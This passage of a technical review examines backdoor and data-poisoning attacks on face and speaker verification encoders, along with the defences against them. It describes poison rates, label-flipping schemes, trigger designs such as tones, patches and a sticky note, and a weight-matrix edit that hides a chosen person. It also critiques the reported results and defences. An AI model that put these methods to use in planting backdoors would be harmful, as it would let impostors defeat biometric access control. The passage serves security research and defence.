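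Later networks with more pre-training have pushed Recall@1 on CUB-200 above 80%, which again makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the loss function. The dispute matters for poisoning research because claims that an attack or defence leaves accuracy intact rely on the same benchmarks. Judging by the error margins in the 2020 experiments, two training runs of the same method commonly differ by about half a point, so a poisoned model that scores half a point below a single clean one may not be damaged.

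The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a broader test of text embeddings. It began in 2022 with 58 datasets for tasks such as search, clustering and classification, and a 2025 extension expanded it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Its leaderboard averages scores across many tasks, so a failure confined to one kind of query barely changes the average.

### Why a backdoored encoder passes

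None of these benchmarks contains the attacker's trigger, so adding more clean test images or keeping them secret doesn't help detect a backdoor. NIST's hidden photos stop developers from tuning their models to the test, but a backdoor planted by a developer would not activate on those photos.

In the master-key study, the clean network scored 94.51% on the LFW list and the nine backdoored ones scored between 93.14% and 94.36%. The worst made about 80 more mistakes than the clean one. This is a real difference, but a customer who receives only the backdoored network has no clean copy to compare it with, and 93% looks like an ordinary score for a slightly weaker model. Le Roux and colleagues ran a more demanding check, with seven small face benchmarks and full error trade-off curves on IJB-B. Their backdoored encoders behaved like the clean ones at every threshold, except for two models that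 failed to train properly.

A test can miss a backdoor even when the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a certain style of glasses, that some people in the test happen to wear. Suppose the glasses appear in 1% of photos at random, and the backdoor makes two faces match only if both have them. Then one impostor pair in 10,000 is affected, and LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs would contain 0.3 of them on average. A backdoor that needs the glasses on only one face would affect about 2% of impostor pairs, or 60 on LFW, lowering accuracy by one percentage point. Larger tests at strict thresholds are more sensitive. Among 8 million impostor pairs, the backdoor that needs glasses on both faces would add about 800 false acceptances, doubling a false acceptance rate of 0.0001. The tester would still have to notice that the faces in those pairs wore the same style of glasses.

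### One trigger or two

To measure a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to test inputs themselves. A verification system takes two inputs, which leaves a choice that changes the meaning of the result. Let a and b be photos of two different people, and let a* and b* be the same photos with the trigger added. Attack success is then one of two shares:

both triggered: the share of pairs in which a* matches b*;

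one triggered: the share of pairs in which a* matches b.

Le Roux and colleagues use the first definition for what they call an all-to-one attack, in which an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger and anyone who later wears it can pass as the accomplice. They use the second definition for a master-face attack, in which the victim enrolled normally and has no connection to the attacker.

Making two triggered faces match each other is far easier than making one triggered face match other people. In the first case, the encoder only has to map all triggered faces to one region of the embedding space, wherever that is. In the second, the triggered face has to match people who are spread all over the space. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, nearly everyone would lie at about 90 degrees from any given point, well outside a 63-degree threshold, so a single fixed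 embedding could match almost nobody. The two figures can therefore be very different for the same encoder. Some encoders that Le Roux and colleagues trained for master-face attacks scored at least 95.5% when both faces had the trigger, but no master-face attack in the study exceeded 15.2% when only one did.

The master-key study also counts pairs with one attacker face, but its system passes the difference between the two embeddings to trained decision layers instead of applying a distance threshold. Guo and colleagues matched each attacker photo against one photo of each of LFW's 5,749 people and counted the share accepted. They also report a three-try version, which counts a victim as impersonated if any of three attacker photos is accepted. For one attacker at the lowest poison rate, the three photos succeeded 65%, 77% and 76% of the time. If the tries were independent, the combined rate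 would be 98%, but it was 84% because the photos often failed on the same victims.

A third kind of measure is the attack's success rate against the whole system. Le Roux and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the rates at which triggered faces get through face detection, the check for a live person, and matching. If those rates were, hypothetically, 90%, 50% and 100%, a perfect backdoor in the encoder would succeed 45% of the time.

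All of these numbers depend on the threshold, since a lenient system accepts more triggered pairs and more ordinary impostors. Some triggered pairs would match even without a backdoor. The clean network in the master-key study accepted the attackers' photos for 0.55% to 1.78% of LFW victims. Poor image quality can raise this baseline. Grother shows that ordinary algorithms give high similarity scores to different people when the photos are very small. A trigger that hides or blurs much of the face might have the same effect, so a fair test compares the backdoored encoder with a clean one on the same triggered pairs, with thresholds that give both the same false acceptance rate.

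## Poisoned pairs that let one face or voice match everyone

The master-key attack of Guo and colleagues lets one person pass as anyone enrolled. It targets a twin network that uses trained decision layers instead of a distance threshold. The network's encoder turns each photo into a vector of 1,792 numbers. Two decision layers take the absolute difference between the two vectors at each coordinate and output the probability that both photos show the same person. The system accepts the match if that probability is above 0.5.

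### Poisoning the decision layers

Guo and colleagues trained on VGGFace2, a collection of face photos, after removing 564 people who also appear in the test collections. This left 2.9 million photos of 8,077 people. They built pairs from these photos, half of them matching. They then picked a share of the pairs at random, replaced the first photo in each with a photo of the attacker, and labelled the pair as matching. At a poison rate of 1%, each batch of 3,584 pairs contained about 36 false ones. The whole training run contained about 200,000, all made using the same ten photos of the attacker.

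The attackers were the three researchers themselves, so the clean data presumably contained no correctly labeled pairs with their faces to directly contradict the false labels. Guo and colleagues also froze the encoder, taken from an existing model, and trained only the decision layers, so the backdoor is entirely in those layers. A customer could remove it by keeping the encoder and replacing those layers with a plain threshold on the distance between embeddings.

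Guo and colleagues do not analyse how the decision layers recognise the attacker from differences alone, but it is probably because the attacker has unusual values in many coordinates. Suppose one coordinate is close to 0.1 for most people and 0.9 for the attacker. The difference is then about 0.8 between the attacker and almost any victim, but small for most other pairs. Many such coordinates together form a pattern that the layers can learn to accept as a match.

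To test the backdoor, Guo and colleagues took three new photos of each attacker with different cameras, lighting and poses. They matched the photos against the LFW faces and, for one attacker, against 1,595 video frames from YouTube Faces (YTF). Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only slightly on LFW and stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the clean network's 85.9% on YTF. The table gives the share of victims that the attacker could impersonate.

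| Poison rate | LFW, one try | LFW, three tries | YTF, one try | YTF, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 2.6–3.2% | 4% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 68–83% | 90% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 90–98% | 99% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% | 91–99% | 99% |

A later overview by the same three researchers reports a success rate above 90% at a poison rate of 1%. In the original results, only one figure at that rate reaches 90%, and it comes from three tries on YTF with a single attacker. The average success rate for one try on LFW was 71%. The lowest result, 56%, came from a photo taken from the side, and Guo and colleagues note that most training photos were frontal.

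The clean network was also a weak verifier for its time. It scored 94.5% on the LFW list, well below FaceNet's score six years earlier. A bank or a border agency would set a much stricter threshold than 0.5, which would presumably stop some of the false matches.

It is also unclear whether people who look like the attacker would match everyone too. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies a related problem in speech recognition, using a backdoor that suppresses the transcript whenever one chosen person speaks. Random other speakers rarely triggered it. Some people with similar voices triggered it more often, but embedding similarity did not fully explain which ones.

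### How many people one vector can match

Many systems have no trained decision layers. In speaker recognition, according to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), developers commonly scale embeddings to length 1 and compare the cosine between two embeddings with a fixed threshold t. A master key for such a system needs an embedding whose cosine with everyone's embedding is at least t. A short calculation, not taken from these studies, gives an upper limit on how many people one vector can match.

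Suppose people's embeddings are spread evenly in d dimensions, and choose the axes so that the attacker's embedding lies along the first one. The cosine between the attacker and another person is then simply the first coordinate of that person's embedding. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and with an even spread no axis is special, so the average square of each coordinate is 1/d. If a share p of people have a cosine of at least t with the attacker, they alone bring the average squared cosine to at least p·t². This cannot exceed 1/d, so

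p ≤ 1/(d·t²).

With 512 dimensions and a cosine threshold of 0.3, one vector can match at most 2.2% of people. With FaceNet's 128 dimensions and threshold of 1.1 (a cosine of 0.45), the limit is 3.9%. The true share is usually far lower. If embeddings are spread perfectly evenly in 512 dimensions, it is a few in a trillion at the same 0.3 threshold. An attacker can match more people by using several triggers, but would need at least 47 to match everyone in the 512-dimension case.

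Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but the formula still holds if 1/d is replaced by the average squared cosine between the attacker's vector and people's embeddings, which can be much larger in some directions. If everyone's embedding has a cosine of 0.35 with one shared direction and is otherwise evenly spread, a vector along that direction matches everybody at a threshold of 0.3. The average cosine between two strangers is only 0.35², or about 0.12, so ordinary impostors would almost never match and the system would do well in tests. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a speaker encoder paper, corrects for a milder version of this problem called hubness, in which some points lie spuriously close to many others.

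Poisoning can create such a shared direction, but this also moves different people's embeddings closer together. If one vector has a cosine of at least t with everyone's embedding, the average of all embeddings has a length of at least t, and the average cosine between two randomly chosen people is at least t². That minimum is only 0.09 at a threshold of 0.3, but rises to 0.56 at 0.75.

### Many tones or one voice

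The first attack on speaker verification got around the limit by using many triggers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, assumed an attacker who can change the training data but doesn't control training or know who will enrol. They computed an average embedding for each training speaker with a clean encoder and grouped similar speakers into 20 clusters. Then they inserted a quiet tone into 15% of the training data, with a different frequency for each cluster. Training ties each tone to the voices in its cluster, and a new speaker's voice will probably resemble one of the clusters. During the attack, they played the 20 tones in turn and counted a success if any passed.

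On TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people reading sentences aloud, this worked for 63.5% of enrolments with one encoder (d-vector) and 47.3% with another (x-vector). On 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, the rates were 52.0% and 45.0%. The equal error rate rose by about one percentage point in three of the four cases and by more than four in the fourth.

Zhai and colleagues also tried a single tone for all speakers. In three of the four cases, it matched almost nobody. In the fourth, it matched 99.5% of speakers, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. They had predicted both outcomes. The training objective pushes different speakers' embeddings apart, so the model either doesn't learn a tone shared by all of them or learns it and pulls their embeddings together.

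An attacker who also controls the training can change the objective. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, carried the master-key idea over to voices, with a plain cosine threshold and an encoder that they retrained. Their encoder learns with a loss called GE2E, which pulls each recording towards the average embedding of its speaker and pushes it away from the averages of the other speakers in the batch. They compared two ways of adding the attacker's recordings:

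- The first replaces some speakers' recordings with the attacker's and leaves the loss alone. The loss then pulls the attacker towards the labelled speaker but away from all the others.
- The second keeps the speakers' averages clean and adds a term to the loss that only pulls the attacker towards them.

The table compares these results with those of Zhai and colleagues, all for d-vector encoders. The rows for the attacker's voice come from the version of the attack that uses many copies of one recording.

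| Training data | Equal error rate, TIMIT | Attack success, TIMIT | Equal error rate, VoxCeleb | Attack success, VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.3% | 2.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| One tone for all speakers | 7.7% | 0% | 21.1% | 99.5% |
| Twenty tones, one per cluster | 5.3% | 63.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Attacker's voice, ordinary loss | 5.6% | 10.2% | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| Attacker's voice, added loss term | 4.8% | 87.8% | 14.3% | 83.1% |

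The added term accounts for most of the difference, and someone who can only contribute data can't add it. With ten different recordings, success rose to 92.0% on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb, but Zhao and colleagues counted a success if any of the ten passed, and they tested with the same recordings they had used in training. This is an easier test than the one in the master-key study, which used new photos.

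The encoder produces embeddings of 256 numbers. If these were evenly spread, one vector could match 87.8% of people only at a threshold below about 0.067, which would also accept about 14% of ordinary strangers. The encoder's equal error rate of 4.8% rules that out, so the embeddings must have been quite uneven.

In *MASTERKEY*, a separate project from the similarly named face attack, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) exploited this unevenness without controlling the training. They used a substitute encoder to find the vector closest on average to all the speakers in a public dataset, and synthesised ordinary-sounding speech with that embedding. They added this speech to every training speaker's recordings, making up 15% of the audio, and fine-tuned six existing encoders on the result. They then tried to impersonate 310 people who were not in the training data, counting a cosine above 0.75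 as a success.

With a loss similar to GE2E, the synthetic voice matched all 310 people on the d-vector encoder and 72–88% on the other five encoders. By the calculation above, matching everyone at a threshold of 0.75 means the average cosine between two enrolled speakers was about 0.56 or more. When played through a loudspeaker to a phone up to a metre away, the voice still succeeded more than 80% of the time in most cases.

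But even before any poisoning, the synthetic voice matched 52.2% of speakers on Vgg-M and 64.1% on ECAPA. If the embeddings were evenly spread, even in just 100 dimensions, it could match at most 1.8%. Some of the excess may come from using the same threshold for every encoder, since 0.75 may be lenient for one and strict for another. The high match rate before poisoning also weakens the claim that poisoning 1% of the audio gives a success rate above 40% on three of four encoders, because one of the three is Vgg-M. The poison clearly mattered on the other two, where the voice matched fewer than 5% of speakers when the encoders were clean. On the fourth, d-vector, the attack failed completely at poison rates below 9%.

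### Larger datasets and defences

These tests used at most about a thousand training speakers. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), Fortier, Joshi and colleagues used VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers, and a more accurate encoder with an equal error rate of 2.38%. They report that the cluster attack failed at this scale. They then tried a narrower attack, which ties a clicking sound to one training speaker and uses it to impersonate the enrolled person whose voice is most similar to that speaker's.

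With training speakers fixed in advance, the attack mostly worked less than 20% of the time. When Fortier and colleagues instead picked the 20 most similar pairs from all training and enrolled speakers, several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, all on pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.80. Other attacks failed even though the voices were similar. Most enrolled people have no match that close in the training data; their best is usually between 0.50 and 0.70.

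This is the best evidence so far on a large dataset, and it suggests that attackers who can only add data do not reach the early success rates. It doesn't test the attacker Zhao and colleagues assumed, who controls the training, or include the synthetic average voice. Recent work often avoids the problem. *GDBack* (2026), for example, attacks closed-set identification, where the target speaker is in the training data and the attacker can use that person's label.

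How well a defence works depends heavily on the kind of trigger. A standard method that looks for separate clusters in the network's internal activity found all of the tones from the cluster attack, but only 8–28% of the synthetic voice samples, which resemble normal speech. Guo, Chen and colleagues therefore proposed removing recordings whose embeddings lie very close to the average of the whole dataset. This caught all 50 poisoned recordings among 2,550 and removed no clean ones. However, the test covered only 50 speakers, and an attacker who knew about the filter could try to evade it by placing the poisoned embeddings slightly further from the average.

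*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that filters recordings by pitch and high-frequency energy. One of the attacks it targets raises the pitch of speech and hides a high tone in it. The paper reports that filtering cut this attack's success rate from 95% to 5–15%. Such a filter has no obvious way to detect an attacker's ordinary voice.

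*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks recordings during use and needs only the system's decisions. It makes 26 altered copies of each recording, some mixed with other speech and others with added noise, echo or similar distortions. Mixing in another voice usually changes the decision on a normal recording, while mild distortion usually doesn't. A trigger often reverses one or both of these patterns. Against the cluster attack on speaker verification, the detector had an equal error rate of 1.2%. A fixed tone is among the easiest triggers for it to detect, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on a trigger that is itself a normal voice.

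## Triggers that make strangers match in face recognition

A master face has to match people who enrolled normally, which is hard when their embeddings are well spread out. The all-to-one attack is easier because an insider, such as an employee, enrols while wearing the trigger, which might be a sticker or printed glasses. The system then matches anyone who wears the same trigger to the insider and lets them in.

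The attacker gains only the access the insider already has. But the insider can share it with any number of people, including strangers, and the system will log every visit as the insider's. This resembles lending out an access badge, which face recognition is supposed to prevent.

### How identity labels reserve a region

Le Roux and colleagues planted this backdoor through the identity labels in an encoder's training data. They picked one identity at random, say Bob, added the trigger to photos of many other people, and relabelled those photos as Bob. With a large-margin loss such as ArcFace, training pulls the embedding of each relabelled photo towards Bob's centre. The clean photos of the same people keep their correct labels, so training pulls their embeddings towards those people's own centres. Because only the trigger distinguishes the two groups, the encoder can fit all the labels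 by placing any face with the trigger near Bob's centre.

Because the poisoned photos show many different people, this rule also works for faces that were not in the training data. The region around Bob's centre is now reserved for faces with the trigger. The insider and the attackers don't have to look like Bob, and Bob may never use the system.

The trigger doesn't have to produce an exact embedding. If the system accepts embeddings up to an angle θ apart, any two triggered faces within θ/2 of Bob's centre will match. A cosine threshold of 0.35 corresponds to about 70 degrees, so each triggered face needs to be within about 35 degrees of the centre. The embeddings of clean faces can stay unchanged, so this backdoor need not reduce ordinary accuracy the way a universal match does.

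Le Roux and colleagues also tried a clean-label version, putting the trigger on some of the target's own photos without changing any labels. The encoder then has much less need to learn the trigger, because it can recognise the target by face. They tested this on MobileFaceNet, a small encoder designed for phones, with the trigger on 30% of the target's photos. A small patch made at most 3.5% of triggered strangers match each other, compared with 100% when the labels were false. A faint pattern over the whole face reached 25–62%, depending on the benchmark. A mask-shaped patch reached 100%, perhaps because it hides the features that would otherwise identify the target.

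### Why classifier backdoors transferred badly

Earlier research mostly attacked classifiers that recognize a fixed list of people. Unnervik (2024) noted in a thesis that work on detecting backdoors had also given little or no consideration to open-set algorithms. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether the classifier attacks carry over to open-set recognition. They trained backdoored classifiers on 5 to 100 people, then used the networks to compare faces in an open-set test.

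The table gives results on LFW for a hat trigger and 100 training identities, at a false acceptance rate of 0.001. The last column gives the share of triggered comparisons in which the system failed to link the trigger to the target identity.

| Face model | Genuine pairs rejected, no trigger | Triggered comparisons that failed |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| ArcFace | 41.0% | 26.4% |
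| MagFace | 53.8% | 86.3% |
| QMagFace | 63.3% | 60.7% |

No customer would accept a system that rejects 40% or more of genuine pairs, and the backdoor still usually failed in three of the four models. Voth and colleagues conclude that closed-set attacks perform poorly in open-set recognition.

The number of training identities probably explains much of this. Trained on only 5 people, the ArcFace model rejected 97.9% of genuine pairs, far more than when trained on 100. Serious face encoders train on tens of thousands of people, and a network that has learned to distinguish only 100 is a poor encoder with or without a backdoor. The results therefore show that backdooring a small classifier does not produce a usable backdoored encoder, but they are weaker evidence about poisoned labels in a large training set.

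Voth and colleagues' solution was a new training objective called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. The bachelor's thesis that introduced the method, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), describes one part of the loss that trains the network to behave normally without a trigger and another that trains the malicious behaviour with one. This addresses both columns of the table, since the attacker no longer relies on a classifier's labels to preserve good embeddings as a side effect. Voth and colleagues tested the loss on two large datasets, with several face models and both physical and digital triggers, and present it as an effective way to plant open-set backdoors.

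Like the extra loss term that Zhao and colleagues used for voices, however, the method requires control of the training.

### Poisoned data is enough

Le Roux and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need a special loss to make strangers match. They took five clean encoders, trained with large-margin losses on thousands of identities, and fine-tuned them on data in which 5% of the photos had a trigger and a false label. They tried a patch covering at most 10% of the face and a diffuse pattern covering all of it. With either trigger, all five encoders matched strangers 100% of the time on all seven face benchmarks when both photos had the trigger.

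They then lowered the poison rate for the patch on MobileFaceNet. The middle column below follows from their batch size of 1,024 photos.

| Poison rate | Poisoned photos per batch, on average | Attack success across seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.4–4.2% |

Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden failure to batch size. Each batch without poisoned photos pushes the weights towards fitting clean data, which may erase the encoder's response to the trigger before the trigger next appears. They place the limit at about one poisoned photo per batch. By the arithmetic above, the attack still worked at half that rate, when only about 40% of batches contained any poisoned photos. At 0.01% poisoning, about one batch in ten contained any.

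This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied the poison rate, not the batch size. The total number of poisoned photos also fell by a factor of five between the last two rows, which could be the real cause. If the number of poisoned photos per batch is the cause instead, training an encoder with larger batches would make the same data more dangerous.

Even the low rates in the table involve many photos under one name. ArcFace's largest collection has 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people, an average of 68 each. In a collection that size, a poison rate of 5% would put 290,000 photos under Bob's name, and a rate of 0.05% would still put 2,900 there. Le Roux and colleagues therefore recommend using many identities and limiting the number of photos for each. Here, a limit of 500 photos would keep the poison for any one identity below 0.01%, the rate at which their attack failed.

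An attacker might evade the limit by spreading the poison across identities. Le Roux and colleagues did something similar in their master-face attacks, putting the trigger on photos of many people and randomly shuffling the labels of those photos. The attacks hardly worked, with the best result, 15.2%, coming from their weakest encoder on a benchmark that compares frontal photos with profiles. On LFW, none exceeded 0.9%.

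The loss may explain this, because random labels pull triggered faces towards thousands of different centres at once, and the best compromise is an embedding that favours no identity. But all triggered faces may share that embedding, so they can still match each other. With the diffuse pattern, they matched 88.1% of the time on a poisoned IR-SE-50 encoder, compared with 21.0% on the clean one. The patch had no such effect on the same encoder. A limit on photos per identity would not obviously prevent these matches.

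### A disguise instead of poison

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes FIBA, an attack that makes strangers match without poisoning the encoder. An insider enrols while wearing a specially designed printed patch, and anyone wearing a copy can then pass as the insider. The attack corrupts only the stored reference.

FIBA exploits encoders' heavy dependence on a small part of the face. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photos of different people and covered the same region of the face in both photos. Covering the eyes and nose made the embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. Their patch covers important features with a shared pattern. They adjusted the pattern until many different faces wearing it had embeddings close to that of the insider wearing it. They also penalised sharp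 colour changes, which print badly, and visible edges, which might reveal the patch to a detector.

An ordinary adversarial patch has the harder task of moving the attacker's embedding all the way to the victim's normal one.

Chen and colleagues designed patches using one encoder and tested them on six, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.35 as a match. Strangers wearing the patch always matched on the encoder used for the design. On the other five, they matched 92–100% of the time when the design photos came from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits. With lower-quality design photos, the match rate fell as low as 52%. Strangers without patches matched at most 1.5% of the time, but their faces were uncovered, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding the eyes and nose.

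Chen and colleagues also attacked five commercial recognition services and three devices. They report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, including on devices that check for a live person.

The insider still has to enrol with something stuck to their face. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, users reported that they were rarely supervised during enrolment, and some systems let people upload their own photo. Staff who ask people to remove stickers and unusual glasses before the reference photo would stop both FIBA and the version with a poisoned encoder.

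### Following a trigger through the system

A face goes through three steps before it reaches the encoder. A detector finds it and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step uses the landmarks to rotate and crop the face to a standard position. A liveness check is then meant to reject faces shown in printed photos or on screens. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 such pipelines from two detectors, two liveness checks and five encoders, and poisoned one network at a time.

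Two attacks target the detector. The fake-face attack labels the trigger itself as a face in the training data. The detector then crops the trigger and passes it on, so the clean encoder compares two pictures of the same pattern. The landmark attack rotates the landmarks on triggered faces by 30 degrees. The alignment step then tilts the face, so the encoder receives a kind of picture that was rare in its training data.

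The table shows the triggers' rates through one pipeline, which uses MobileFaceNet as the encoder and AENet for the liveness check. The end-to-end rate is the product of the other three rates.

| Poisoned network and trigger | Detected | Passed liveness check | Strangers matched | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Encoder, diffuse pattern | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
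| Liveness check, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check, diffuse pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Detector, fake face, diffuse pattern | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Detector, landmarks, diffuse pattern | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| None (FIBA) | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The patch works almost perfectly on the poisoned encoder, but the liveness check rejects four out of five faces that wear it, while it would pass 96% of ordinary live faces. FIBA, which uses a clean encoder, does slightly better than the patch on the poisoned encoder. An attacker who can get an insider to enrol in disguise therefore gains little from also poisoning the encoder, except perhaps a smaller and less conspicuous trigger.

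The diffuse pattern passes the liveness check more easily, but its high scores are poor evidence of a backdoor in the encoder, because the pattern alone makes 89.6% of strangers match on a clean encoder (fourth row). Poisoning the encoder raises this to only 95.3%. The fourth row uses photos of prints and screens, while the poisoned encoder was tested on live faces. If the clean encoder's rate also held for live faces, the second row's end-to-end rate would still be about 67% without any poisoning. The patch does show a backdoor, since it makes only 2.9% of strangers match on the clean encoder. Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that a diffuse pattern over the whole face is also hard to wear.

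These results are partly due to a lenient threshold. In this pipeline, 3.7% of ordinary stranger pairs match, which is too high for most door-access systems. The IR-SE-50 encoder matches only 0.7% of ordinary stranger pairs. When that encoder is clean, the diffuse pattern makes 21.0% of strangers match, and the glasses make 23.8% match.

The landmark attack's 93.4% result depends on which model performs the liveness check. When Le Roux and colleagues replaced AENet with MobileNetV2, only 1.6% of the tilted faces passed the check, and end-to-end success fell to 0.9%. The fake-face attack was far less sensitive to this change and still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Averaged over all 20 pipelines, the diffuse pattern succeeded 74.8% of the time with the fake-face attack and 36.5% with the landmark attack.

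The end-to-end rates count only one pass through the detector and the liveness check. If the system applies the same checks at enrolment, the insider has to pass them too. If the two passes were independent, that would cut the success rate of a single attempt with the patch from about 20% to about 4%. But most systems allow retries, and the insider needs to succeed only once.

Testing the whole pipeline also exposed a failure that did not show up on LFW, a short benchmark. One encoder, a GhostFaceNetV2 model with shuffled labels and a patch trigger, scored 98.9% on LFW, the same as the clean version. Inside the pipeline, it matched 99.6% of strangers who had no trigger. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the alignment step, which can add grey padding around a face, activated the backdoor on every photo. The larger IJB-B benchmark revealed the problem, with a false rejection rate of 99.1%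 at a false acceptance rate of 0.001.

### A sticky note at the camera

Most of these rates come from triggers added to existing photos with software. For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues chose a beige sticky note. They photographed it 20 times at different angles and poisoned a MobileFaceNet encoder with the cropped pictures, varying the note's appearance so that the backdoor would tolerate changes in position and light. In digital tests, the backdoor made every pair of strangers match.

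Le Roux and colleagues then photographed ten people holding the note, nine times over two days, in front of a webcam connected to a full pipeline. About 70% of stranger pairs matched when both photos came from the same day, but only about 20% did when the photos came from different days. They attribute the drop to changes in lighting and other conditions. The lower figure is more realistic for this attack, because the insider normally enrols well before anybody else uses the trigger, but it is a rough estimate based on only ten people.

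The note also had to be visible and intact. The attack failed when a hand covered two or more of its sides, when someone crossed it out with a pen, or when squeezing it made the light fall on it unevenly. The backdoor apparently depended on clean edges and a large beige area.

Poisoning the face detector worked better in physical tests. Le Roux and colleagues printed the trigger for the fake-face attack on white paper, and the detector reliably treated it as a face. When the insider and the attacker used the same printed pattern, more than 95% of attempts succeeded. In the landmark attack, however, the landmarks flickered between their correct and rotated positions.

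### Removing the identities learned fastest

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that an encoder trained from scratch learns the poisoned identity sooner than the real ones. A patch is a simple feature that looks the same in every poisoned photo, while a real face varies with pose, age and light. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, uses this difference in learning speed. The training program records how often the encoder assigns each person's photos to the correct identity. After every 500 batches, it deletes the most accurately classified identity from the training set and resets the counts. Pruning stops after ten deletions.

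If Bob is the poisoned identity, deleting him removes all the poisoned photos. Further training on clean data then makes the trigger stop working. In tests on all five encoders, attack success had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, so the poisoned identity was among the first six deleted. Even without the other nine deleted identities, the final encoders performed about as well as normally trained ones.

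The published pseudocode contains an error that would defeat this purpose. It uses "arg min", which selects the identity with the lowest accuracy for deletion, although the text and the pseudocode's comment both specify the one with the highest. Code that follows the printed version would delete the identities that are hardest for the encoder to predict and keep the poison.

The defence also relies on comparing how quickly the model learns each identity when training starts from random weights. Many developers instead start with a pre-trained encoder, as Le Roux and colleagues did when they planted their backdoors. Such an encoder already separates faces well, so many real identities may reach high accuracy immediately and the poisoned one may not stand out. If the downloaded encoder already contains the backdoor, the new training set may contain no poisoned identity to delete.

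An attacker who knows about the defence could poison more than ten identities, or shuffle the labels so that no single identity contains the poison. A trigger that takes longer to learn might also escape the early deletions. The tests do not cover these cases. The method adds little work for a developer who trains from scratch on other people's data, but it requires access to the training process. For a finished system, Le Roux and colleagues suggest model pairing, which compares the embeddings of several encoders, as a possible defence. It needs at least one encoder known to be clean.

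## Backdoors put directly into a finished encoder

Developers often build on a downloaded encoder with its weights frozen, because training their own would take millions of images and expensive hardware. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) consider two attackers who could exploit this: a provider who plants a backdoor in an encoder before releasing it, and an outsider who downloads someone else's clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Neither attacker touches the developer's data or training, and the outsider doesn't need the encoder's original training data.

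An altered encoder may not look suspicious, because developers often publish fine-tuned versions of each other's models. An attacker can claim that the new weights work better for some task. The claim is especially plausible if only the last layer has changed, since ordinary fine-tuning often changes only the last layers.

### Hiding one person

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, plant a backdoor in a face encoder by multiplying its last weight matrix by another matrix, without any training. The backdoor responds to ordinary photos of people the attacker chose in advance, with no trigger. It can make the system fail to recognise one person or match two different people. The attacker needs photos of only the chosen people.

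The edit relies on projection, which removes the part of every embedding that lies along one direction. If x is a vector of length 1 in that direction, an embedding v becomes

v − (v·x)x,

where v·x is the component of v along x.

To hide Chris, the attacker averages the embeddings of Chris's photos and projects along that average. In three dimensions, embeddings are points on a globe. Suppose Chris's average lies at the north pole, and three of the photos lie 10 degrees away from it in different directions:

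(0.17, 0, 0.98), (−0.17, 0, 0.98) and (0, 0.17, 0.98).

No two of them are more than 20 degrees apart, so they match. Projection sets the last coordinate to zero and leaves

(0.17, 0, 0), (−0.17, 0, 0) and (0, 0.17, 0).

These vectors are short, but the system compares only their directions, which are now 90 or 180 degrees apart. The photos matched because they shared one large coordinate, which the edit removed. In 512 dimensions, the remaining part of each embedding has a nearly random direction, so most pairs of Chris's photos end up about 90 degrees apart.

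A person whose photos lie on the equator is unaffected. Photos at (0.98, 0.17, 0) and (0.98, −0.17, 0) already have zero height, so they stay 20 degrees apart.

On a three-dimensional globe, many people's embeddings would be close enough to the pole for projection to damage them. Two photos of another person, both at latitude φ, help show how this changes with more dimensions. The difference between their embeddings has no component along the pole, so projection leaves it unchanged. But projection shortens each embedding from length 1 to cos φ, so scaling them back to length 1 divides their squared distance by cos²φ.

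An embedding at latitude φ has height sin φ above the equator. If embeddings are spread evenly in d dimensions, the average squared height is 1/d, so the average of cos²φ is (d − 1)/d. In three dimensions this average is 2/3, and squared distances typically grow by about half. In 512 dimensions the average is 511/512, and squared distances grow by about 0.2%. These estimates treat two photos as having the same latitude, which is rarely exactly true but is a good approximation in 512 dimensions, where the heights of two random embeddings differ on average by at most about 0.06.

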